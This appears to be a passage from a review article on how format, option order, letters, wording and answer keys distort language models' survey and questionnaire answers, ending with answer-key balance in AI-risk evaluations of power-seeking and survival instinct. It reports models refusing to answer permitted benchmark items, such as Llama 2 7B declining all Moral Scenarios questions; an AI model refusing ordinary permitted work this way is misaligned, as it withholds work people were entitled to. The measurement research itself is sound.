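In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions have no correct answer for a model. For example, one asks for a person's sex, and another asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer letters as its first token.

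Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answers. It is 0 when one answer gets all the probability and 1 when every answer gets the same amount. People's answers to the question about sex are split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" to the question about giving birth, but the models' entropy hardly depended on the question. It depended mainly on model size, because the small models put most of their probability on A.

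The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. In base models, which have had no training as chatbots, the entropy of the averaged answers was close to 1 on every question, whatever the model's size. This shows that the options' content had hardly any effect on the average. The models did not necessarily answer at random each time, because a model that always answers A, an extreme case of position lock, also has an entropy of 1 after averaging.

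Models further trained as chatbots varied more from question to question, but their averaged answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most like people's, yet they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This affects studies of which social group a model most resembles. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly split answers, regardless of the models' training.

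A further experiment randomised the letter and place of each option independently and collected 3,000 responses to each question from older base models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA. On most questions, the models showed a significant preference for certain letters and for certain places. Letter preferences were more common, and the lean towards A was usually stronger than the lean towards the first option, especially in small models. Place preferences declined more clearly than letter preferences as models grew.

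The researchers suspected that A was popular because it often begins an English sentence. The word "I" begins sentences even more often, so they replaced the label B with I, and the small models then favoured I over A. They also tried a set of letters, beginning with R, S, N and L, that rarely stand alone as words. With these more neutral labels, letter preferences became somewhat less common, but preferences for a place became much stronger. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) similarly reports that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options have no letters.

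### Evidence for the place

In some newer models, an option's place in the list matters at least as much as its letter. *Prism-1* (2026) tested two models by moving the letters and the options separately and counting how many answers changed.

| What moved | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the letters | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| Only the options, each keeping its letter | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Both, as in an ordinary shuffle | 11.9% | 20.0% |

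Training the models on 9,100 decisions with shuffled options reduced these figures, but moving only the options still changed 8.4% of Gemma's answers and 6.8% of Qwen's. These results don't show that Zheng and colleagues were wrong about the older models. The figures also count changes in every direction, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured a consistent lean.

The direction of the lean can also depend on the answer format. In a study of moral judgements, Huang and Zhang found that changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference, but changing the order of the options did in 20 of 90 comparisons, most of them involving GPT-5 mini. That model leaned 15.8 points towards the first option when it restated its verdict freely, but 23.3 points towards the last in the yes/no format. A preference for the first option in one test may therefore not hold in another test that uses the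 same items.

### Written answers and first-token probabilities

Zheng and colleagues read the open-weight models' answers from the probabilities of the first token, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did so for all their models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked whether models' written answers are as sensitive to the order of the options. They told four chat models to reply to MMLU questions with a single letter, and trained a classifier to find the answer in each reply.

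They then shuffled the options of each question several times and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy in bits. The entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same content and 2 if its choices fall evenly on four options. The table also gives the share of questions on which the most probable first letter differed from the model's written answer.

| Model | First letter differs from written answer | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
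|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

In three of the models, the written answers were steadier than the first-token answers. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, they also showed less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Mistral 7B was the exception because it usually began with a letter, as instructed, so both methods gave nearly the same answer.

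A reply may begin with "Sure!" and give the letter later. A tester who compares the first-token probabilities of A, B, C and D is then comparing letters that the model was unlikely to write at that point. The model may also refuse to answer. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in a category called "Moral Scenarios", but a tester who looked only at the first token would still have recorded a letter for each. The written replies in that category had a perfect score for evenness only because the model never answered. Questions about values are more likely to prompt refusals, so a tester who uses them should report how often the model declined along with any measure of bias.

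Written answers also show position bias. Even the most consistent model in the table, Mistral 7B, had an entropy of 0.52, and shuffling the options changed its answers more than misspelling the question did.

### Reward models

Fine-tuning may be one source of position bias. Developers often train chatbots to write replies that a reward model scores highly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found position bias in all five reward models they tested.

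They moved the correct answer through positions A to D and recorded how often each of five reward models gave it the highest score. They also repeated the test without letters, listing the options in a sentence such as "The answer is either 12, 15, 18, or 20", so that only the place in the list could matter. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy differed by 4.4 to 37.2 points between having the correct answer first and having it last. On MMLU, the gap was at most 3.3 points in four of the models and 19.1 in the fifth, an older one based on DeBERTa. The older model favoured the last option, and the other four favoured the first.

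A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to favour options in the same places. Fein and colleagues did not test this, but the sizes of the gaps suggest that any effect would depend on both the subject and the reward model.

### Newer models, reasoning and other languages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2. Those with published sizes ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. They put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the accuracies. They kept the letters in alphabetical order, so the results do not separate position bias from label bias.

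The table shows the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst position. The last column is an average for Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five examples | English, step by step | Other languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
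| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. For direct answers in English, the evidence is mixed. Qwen3-1.7B has the largest gap, but Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both have larger gaps than Qwen3-8B. Examples placed before the question can increase the bias, perhaps because their correct answers are not spread evenly over the letters. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B.

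The evidence on reasoning is clearer. Adding "Let's think step by step" narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and widened it slightly in DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues also tested the two DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even, and DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve. Li and colleagues describe models that reason this way as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only these two.

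In all eight models, the average gap was larger outside English, even with step-by-step reasoning. The gap also varied widely between languages. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but only 4.1 in Spanish, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 in Arabic but only 2.6 in Chinese. Each of these languages had 1,425 questions, about a tenth of the English number, so a gap of two points could be due to chance, but the larger gaps could not.

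### When no answer is correct

A model can prefer a letter or a place and still show only a small gap in accuracy, because what it knows can outweigh the preference. In terms of the PriDe formula, suppose a model favours A over B by two to one. If the content makes "Paris" fifty times as probable as "Rome", the model answers "Paris" under either letter. But if the content makes "be honest" only 1.2 times as probable as "be kind", the same preference leads the model to choose whichever option is labelled A.

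Results from knowledge tests fit this account. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, PriDe mostly changed answers to which the model had given a low probability. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba, who tested four commercial models in every order of the options. Tamba detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right too often for the order to show an effect.

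*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant position bias on law school admission questions. Shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. In the small models, about as many answers became right as became wrong. The study takes this as a sign of randomness rather than position bias, but position bias could produce the same balance, because a shuffle moves about as many correct answers into a favoured place as out of it. The study also tested how often models chose each letter and found no significant unevenness, which is better evidence against position bias.

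*Bits or permutations?* also gives a formula that helps to explain the difference between knowledge and value questions. If every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices over a whole test equals

the share of questions whose answer changes with the order × the unevenness of the choices on those questions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's choices are uneven by 20 points on the questions whose answers change. If 5% of the answers change, the unevenness over the whole test is 1 point, and if 50% change, it is 10 points. A strong model may have few answers that can change on a knowledge test but many on a test of values.

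The order of the options need not have much effect on a model's answer, because models give firm answers to some moral questions. In the study by Huang and Zhang, 82.7% of the combinations of model and item produced the same verdict in all 33 repetitions, which included both orders of the options. Listing a verdict first made it only 2.1 points more likely on average. *CCD-Bench* (2025), which gave 17 models 2,182 cultural dilemmas with ten options each, classified its position effects as negligible. However, for two of the ten cultural groups whose values the options represented, about 15.5% of the choices came from the first place in the list, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread. These figures pool all 17 models, so opposite biases in different models could have cancelled out.

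Other judgement tasks show clearer preferences for a position. In *PerSo* (2026), models chose between two persuaders in random order. Twelve of the fifteen models chose the first 45% to 58% of the time, but the other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. One of the three was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had the smallest gap of any model when answering MMLU questions directly in English. The two tests differ in several ways, but the contrast shows why a model's good result on one can't be assumed to hold on the other.

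In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review earlier work on position bias as background to a test of cultural values that has no correct answers. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same place up to 91.67% of the time, and a study of World Values Survey questions that found a preference for the last option. In their view, researchers agree that the bias can be large but dispute its direction.

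A tester can measure this preference directly by giving every option the same text, so that only letters and places differ. *Maya a1* (2026) did this with a model built to make decisions rather than write text. Training on shuffled lists had removed most of the effect of order on realistic questions, but the model still chose certain places more often when the options were identical.

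## How far do answers move when only the format changes?

Besides choosing letters and an order for the options, a tester must choose the punctuation, spacing, wording and reply instructions. These choices can greatly change a language model's answers, even though they should not matter to a respondent who understands the question.

### Colons, spaces and capitals

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for generating prompts that differ only in layout. The rules varied the separator between a heading and its text, spaces and line breaks, capitalization, and the numbering of options, such as "(A)", "[A]" or "I". They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with solved examples in the same layout before each question.

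For each task, the study tested ten randomly chosen layouts and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and several tasks had differences of more than 70. Differences remained with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. With 320 layouts, the median difference was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

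In one task, Llama 2 7B had to decide which of four types of stereotype a passage involved. It was right 4.3% of the time when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% of the time without the colons. Guessing would give about 25% if the four types were equally common, so the colons seem to have made the model favour particular wrong answers rather than just adding random errors.

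Sclar and colleagues found no layout that worked well for every model. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other model led by at least two points in another layout about 14% of the time. The effects of small changes were also hard to predict. When the researchers altered a layout in two steps, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three accuracy scores were in random order.

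These were older models, and the tasks had correct answers. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares such tasks with questions about beliefs, including items from political and values questionnaires. It finds that the effect of a prompt change depends on the model, the type of question and the kind of change.

### Forcing an answer

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose from four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

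Without such a prompt, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked an option. Even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. In 95 of 100 sampled replies that picked no option, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion.

The researchers then tried firmer instructions, telling the models first that they had to choose, then that the user would otherwise lose their job, and finally that the user's grandmother would die as well. GPT-3.5 gave a valid answer at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned harm. The instruction therefore affects which models receive a score.

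Rewording the opening question also changed the answers. The team tried ten wordings on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that gave the most valid answers. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" each proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. Mistral agreed with 14 of the 62 propositions under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 23.

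Changing a few answers can change the score a lot. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed the test's scoring rule and found that moving one economic answer from one extreme to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average. Two or three such moves would be enough to explain Mistral's 2.4-point shift.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* also separates variation between runs from variation between prompts:

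total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance of the prompts' averages

Suppose a model scores −2 on average with one prompt and −4 with another, and repeated runs of each prompt have a variance of 0.5. If the tester uses both prompts equally often, the variance between the prompts' averages is 1, so the total variance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Röttger and colleagues always took the most probable token, which left almost no variation between runs, so the differences they found came from the prompts. But the formula does not show whether changing the prompt moved all the answers in the same direction or some up and others down.

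In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked the two models to write short texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in the written texts, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Random changes would be very unlikely to all go the same way. Either the multiple-choice format favours agreement or the written format favours disagreement, and the comparison cannot show which.

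Röttger and colleagues describe the written answers as generally more right-leaning and libertarian. Their percentages imply that, across the two models, 11 of 16 changes on economic propositions were to the right and 20 of 26 on social propositions were towards the libertarian end. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, its political direction depended entirely on how agreement with the proposition was scored. A general lean towards disagreeing would look like a political shift if it mostly affected propositions scored in the same direction.

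### Eleven versions of a values survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested a wider range of changes. They gave nine chat models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each model answered every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered versions. This produced 167,400 answers in total, which the researchers call "interviews". They prompted the models to pick an option and reply only with its label.

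For ten of the altered versions, the table shows the percentage of questions on which the 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original version.

| Change | Average of nine models | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased question and reversed options | 27 | 24 | 44 | 0 |
| Paraphrased question | 35 | 53 | 61 | 0 |
| Reversed options | 37 | 69 | 50 | 0 |
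| Typing errors with neighbouring keys | 39 | 66 | 56 | 0 |
| Even number of options | 40 | 55 | 60 | 3 |
| Typing errors with random letters | 40 | 68 | 52 | 3 |
| Synonyms | 48 | 58 | 58 | 13 |
| Two letters swapped | 49 | 73 | 76 | 10 |
| Added plea not to refuse | 52 | 74 | 82 | 11 |
| "Don't know" removed | 54 | 76 | 73 | 11 |

Paraphrasing the question and reversing the options had the largest effects, especially when combined. Typos that replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key had almost as large an effect as reversing the options. Most models also gave less stable answers on ten-point scales than on four-point scales.

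The measure is strict, since a single different answer out of 25 counts as a change. Small models also varied more when they answered the same question repeatedly, so some of their changes would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. A second set of 25 answers to the original questions would show how many.

All nine models also chose the first option in the original list more often when the order was reversed and it came last. The increase was 5% in Llama-3.2-1B, 15% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Llama-3.2-3B, 27% in Gemini, 82% in Qwen2.5-7B, 100% in Phi-3.5-mini, 118% in Llama-3.3-70B, 189% in Yi-1.5-6B and 2,027% in Llama-3.1-8B. The last figure is so large partly because Llama-3.1-8B rarely chose the option when it came first. With 1,550 answers to each version of the survey, it can have done so at most 72 times.

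Rupprecht and colleagues call this a recency bias, like the preference for late options among people who hear a list read aloud. It is unclear from their description whether position alone caused it. In their example prompt, "Very important" keeps the number 1 when it moves to the end, but their text describes a reversal in which it takes the highest number. In that case, a preference for high numbers could produce the same result. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that a later version of the study, with 18 models and 334,800 interviews, found the bias in almost all, but not all, of the models.

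Other changes affected models differently. Adding a middle option moved the average answers of Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini and Mistral towards the centre of the scale, but had no consistent effect on smaller models. Asking models not to refuse made the Qwen and Yi models refuse more often on most topics.

### Format effects and differences between cultures

Whether such shifts matter depends on what the tester wants to compare. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared them with differences between countries. The study used 180 four-point survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. One change reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". Another had the models answer with the option's full text instead of its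 number.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers differed by a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Fairly small changes can produce such a shift. Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so moving just over a third of a model's answers up one step would be enough. But the measure compares averages over all the questions, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. An average shift of this size therefore indicates that the answers moved more in one direction than the other, and it could change which country a model appears to resemble most.

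Leaving out a neutral option can also change the conclusion of a study. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, based on GPT-4o's choices between two outcomes, that the model valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries, in both orders. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

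Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced choice largely produced the apparent preferences. But the model could still have a weak preference that appears only when it has to choose, and a habit of giving neutral answers would also produce "No preference" every time. Adding comparisons in which neutrality is hard to defend, such as saving one person or saving ten, would help distinguish these explanations.

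### The order of the questions

In a questionnaire, earlier answers can affect later ones. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half answered in the opposite order. 50% said Clinton was honest and trustworthy when he came first, and 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

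The share of people who answered "yes" for one politician and "no" for the other hardly depended on the order. It was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. This regularity is called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". For any two yes/no questions A and B, it states that

P(yes to A and no to B) + P(no to A and yes to B)

is the same whichever question comes first. The order may change how many people say "yes" to each question, but not how many give different answers to the two. The prediction comes from a model of judgement that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes the state from which a person answers the next. According to Kang, it held closely in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

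Kang proves that a simpler process also satisfies the equality. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Let u and v be the probabilities of "yes" to A and B when each comes first. The probability of giving different answers is then

(1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v],

which stays the same if u and v are exchanged. With r = 0.4 and Gallup's figures for the first question, Clinton rises from 50% to 57% and Gore falls from 68% to 61%, close to the real results. (The formula gives 30% different answers, more than in the poll, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.) The equality generally fails if the respondent repeats "yes" more readily than "no". A violation could therefore come from a habit resembling acquiescence.

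Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with 18 pairs of questions. For each pair, he recorded the model's probabilities for the two answers to the first question, put each answer into the conversation in turn, and recorded the probabilities for the answers to the second question. The equality held to within two percentage points for five of the 18 pairs.

These results are hard to interpret because the model's answers were saturated, with nearly all the probability on one answer. For 17 of the 18 pairs, one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where Kang measured it. A model that is almost certain of every answer lacks the spread of opinion found in a poll, so a single reversed answer can decide whether the equality holds. For one pair, changing the order moved the rate of "yes" to each question by 39 points, but the equality still held. The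 model always gave both questions the same answer, so the share of different answers was zero in either order.

Swapping the letters A and B between the answers changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that Kang tested both ways. Asking the model to answer as an average American of the survey year left seven of eight pairs saturated. Results from one small model cannot show how common saturation is, but a tester who treats token probabilities as a survey distribution should check for it. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids question-order effects.

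### Noise or a response style

Whether a format effect makes tests seem to agree depends more on its direction than its size. Suppose a layout change randomly moves each answer on a five-point scale up or down by one point. On a 40-item test, most of these changes cancel, and the average score typically moves by about 1/√40, or 0.16 points. This noise affects a model's scores on different tests independently, so it weakens the correlations between them.

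If a format instead makes a model answer half a point higher on every item, the average rises by half a point however many items the test has. The same shift occurs on any other test with that format and keying, so it acts as a response style. If its size differs between models, it can strengthen correlations between the tests.

Repeating the test does not show whether a format change biases the average score or only adds noise. A model may change the same ten answers every time the colons are removed, but if five go up and five go down by similar amounts, the changes still count as noise for the average score.

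The preference for the last option in the World Values Survey is a response style, because it has the same direction across many questions and varies in strength between models. If two tests both end their lists with "strongly agree", this preference would raise a model's scores on both. The one-way changes on the Political Compass Test and the average shifts that Khan and colleagues measured also behave like response styles.

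Most of the layout effects in Sclar and colleagues' study look like noise because they varied erratically between layouts and models, but the stereotype task suggests that a layout can also shift answers in one direction. The reversals in Kang's study had no common direction. It is unclear whether typing errors and paraphrases shifted the survey answers randomly or in one direction, because the share of unchanged answers does not show which way the others moved.

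A tester can report both the share of answers that changed and the average change, counting moves towards agreement as positive and moves away as negative. If 30% of the answers change but the average change is close to zero, the changes are mostly noise. If nearly all of them go towards agreement, the format has produced a response style.

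## How can a habit unrelated to content make two tests correlate?

A response habit can make scores on two tests of unrelated traits correlate if some models have the habit more strongly than others. The strength of the correlation depends largely on the tests' answer keys.

### How the bias enters one score

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of a trait, a bias and random noise. The algebra is simplest if answers are measured from the middle of the scale, so that a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 counts as +1. Let T be a model's trait and b its bias, with a positive b meaning a lean towards agreeing. Leaving out the noise, the model answers

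- T + b on a forward-keyed item, and
- −T + b on a reverse-keyed item.

Only the trait changes sign, because the bias does not depend on what the item says. Reverse scoring then turns −T + b into T − b. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the test score is

(1 − p)(T + b) + p(T − b) = T + (1 − 2p)b.

If a test has no reverse-keyed items, the whole bias enters the score. If a quarter of the items are reversed, half of the bias remains, and if half are reversed, it cancels out. If every item is reversed, the whole bias is subtracted from the score.

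The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so p is 0.45 and a tenth of the bias remains. A model that answers 4 to every item scores 3.1 on this scale.

### How it enters two scores

Suppose the same models take a second test, and call the traits T₁ and T₂ and the reversed shares p₁ and p₂. Covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together across models. Multiplying out the two scores gives one term for the two traits, one for the bias with itself, and two that combine the bias with a trait. If the bias is unrelated to the traits, the last two are zero, which leaves

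covariance of scores = covariance of traits + (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) × variance of the bias.

This result assumes that the bias adds the same amount to every answer, that it is independent of both traits, and that each model has the same bias in both tests.

Suppose two unrelated traits each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across models, a bias has a standard deviation of 0.6, and there is no item noise. The variances are 0.09 for each trait and 0.36 for the bias. If all items in both tests are forward, the covariance is 0.36 and each score has a variance of 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, so the correlation is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. If a quarter of the items in each test are reversed, the bias enters each score at half strength. The covariance falls to 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, the variance of each score to 0.18, and the correlation to 0.5.

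| First test | Second test | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forward | All forward | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| All forward | A quarter reversed | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| A quarter reversed | A quarter reversed | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Balanced | Any | 0 | 0 |
| All forward | All reversed | −0.36 | −0.8 |

Item noise would weaken these correlations a little. With 30 items per test and a noise standard deviation of 1 on each answer, the correlation of 0.8 would fall to about 0.75.

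Response styles have similar effects in people. According to *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, they are consistent across tests of different traits and typically inflate covariances. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* adds that acquiescence makes relationships between constructs look stronger when the items are positively worded and weaker when they are inversely worded. The formula gives the weaker relationship if only one of the two tests is inversely worded. If both are, the two minus signs cancel and the relationship again looks stronger than it is.

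A shared bias can also make many tests correlate. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 47.1% of the variance in models' scores on 45 questionnaires. If every pair of questionnaires correlated equally, a correlation of about 0.46 would produce that figure. According to the formula, a bias slightly weaker than the trait differences could cause such correlations between all-forward tests, but so could related traits.

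### The same result for lettered tests

On a lettered test, the target answer is the option that counts towards the trait. Let q be the share of items on which the target answer is A. A model's lean is the rate at which it chooses A minus the rate at which it chooses B, measured when A and B are the target answer equally often. A model that then chooses A 65% of the time and B 35% has a lean of 0.3.

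Compared with an even split, this model chooses A 15 percentage points too often, which is half the lean. That raises its score where A is the target answer and lowers it where B is. The total shift is

q × half the lean − (1 − q) × half the lean = (2q − 1) × half the lean.

If 80% of the target answers are labelled A, the shift is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A model whose answers don't depend on risk would score 59% instead of 50% on a test of risk tolerance. If only 20% are labelled A, it would score 41%.

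For two lettered tests, the lean adds (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)/4 times its variance to the covariance between the scores. The same formulas apply to a preference for the first answer listed, with q as the share of target answers that come first.

### When the assumptions do not hold

If a model's bias differs between tests, the covariance of the two biases replaces the variance of one in the formula. In the all-forward example, the correlation becomes 0.8 times the correlation between the biases. Krosnick reports an average correlation of 0.34 between people's acquiescence on different sets of agree/disagree items, which would reduce the correlation in the example to 0.27. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within one inventory or type of instrument, and less stable between self-reports and behavioural tasks. False correlations should therefore be strongest between tests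 with the same format. A weak correlation between two tests does not show that either is free of bias, since each may have a strong bias of its own.

Balanced keys cancel the bias only if it affects forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls an equal effect improbable, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* also does not expect acquiescence to affect all items equally in tests of ability. If reverse-keyed items attract only 60% as much bias, a fifth of the bias on forward-keyed items remains in a balanced test. In the worked example, two such tests would correlate at 0.14, down from 0.8.

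The bias may also be related to a trait. Suppose models that tend to agree also happen to be more tolerant of risk. Balancing the risk test removes the bias from that score, but the score on an unbalanced test of something else still contains it, so the two scores correlate. Both tests need balanced keys to prevent this.

Some habits do not add a fixed amount to each answer. Baumgartner and Steenkamp discuss five response styles in *Response styles in marketing research*, including a preference for the ends of the scale and one for its midpoint. A model that favours the ends of the scale gives stronger answers to both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. After reverse scoring, both kinds of item move its score away from the middle, so balanced keys do not remove the effect.

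Saturation, when an answer has no room left to move, can cause a similar problem. Suppose every model would score 95% on a balanced yes/no test of honesty and 5% on a balanced test of power-seeking, but some models also have a habit that adds 15 points to their rate of "yes", up to a maximum of 100%. On the forward-keyed honesty items, their rate of "yes" rises only from 95% to 100%. On the reverse-keyed items it rises from 5% to 20%, which lowers the score on those items from 95% to 80%. Their honesty score is therefore 90%, and by the same reasoning their power-seeking score is 10%. An equally strong habit of saying "no" gives the same two scores. Across models, honesty and power-seeking scores would be negatively correlated, although all the models have the same traits and both tests are balanced.

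When a study compares only a few models, one unusual model can strongly affect the correlation between two tests. If nine of ten models have no bias and the tenth answers 5 to everything, the standard deviation of the bias is 0.6, the same as in the worked example. Two all-forward tests of unrelated traits would then correlate at about 0.8, only because of that one model.

### How a bias can hide a real correlation

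The covariance from the bias can cancel the covariance from the trait, so that two tests of the same trait do not correlate. Suppose the standard deviations are the same as before, and a quarter of the items are reversed in the first test and three quarters in the second. The trait contributes 0.09 to the covariance and the bias contributes 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.36 = −0.09, so the total is zero.

A bias can reverse the sign of a correlation. If models high in one trait are always equally low in another, two all-forward tests of those traits still correlate at +0.6 in the example.

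Balancing only one test does not solve the problem. Two tests of the same trait, one balanced and one all forward, would correlate at only 0.45. The bias no longer adds to the covariance, but it still lowers the correlation by adding variance unrelated to the trait to the unbalanced test's scores.

### Agreement within one model

A correlation describes how scores vary across models, but testers often want to know about one model. Suppose a model is average in both risk tolerance and power-seeking but leans towards agreement by 0.8 points. It will score 3.8 instead of 3 on an all-forward test of each. A tester may conclude that it is prone to both, when the two tests agree only because the same habit raised both scores.

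If all models leaned equally towards agreeing with statements, they would all look risk-tolerant on one test and power-seeking on the other, but the lean would not make the tests correlate. If half the models leaned towards agreeing and half towards disagreeing, the lean could make the tests correlate strongly even though the average scores were right. Testing more models makes the estimated correlation more precise, but it does not show whether one model's high scores on both tests come from a habit.

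A tester can also compute a correlation within one model by giving it both tests in many layouts. The formula still applies, with the variance of the bias taken across layouts. If some layouts make the model agree more, its scores on two all-forward tests will rise and fall together.

### Answer keys in tests of goals

Many researchers test models' goals with the model-written evaluations that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. One part consists of personas, each with statements that a model accepts or rejects. According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), each persona has 500 statements that it agrees with and 500 that it disagrees with, so a model's lean towards "yes" should largely cancel out.

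Another part, called Advanced AI Risk, has lettered questions on subjects such as power-seeking, survival and corrigibility, which here means a willingness to have one's goals changed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used eight of its question sets and calculated what a model would score by always giving the first answer.

| Set | Items | Options | Score from always giving the first answer |
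|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking personas | 1,000 each | 2 | 50.0% |
| Preference for a smaller, earlier reward | 1,000 | 2 | 50.0% |
| One-boxing (a choice in a philosophical puzzle) | 300 | 2 | 50.0% |
| Wealth-seeking | 985 | 2 | 48.3% |
| Power-seeking | 998 | 2 to 7 | 37.7% |
| Survival instinct | 953 | 2 to 8 | 61.9% |

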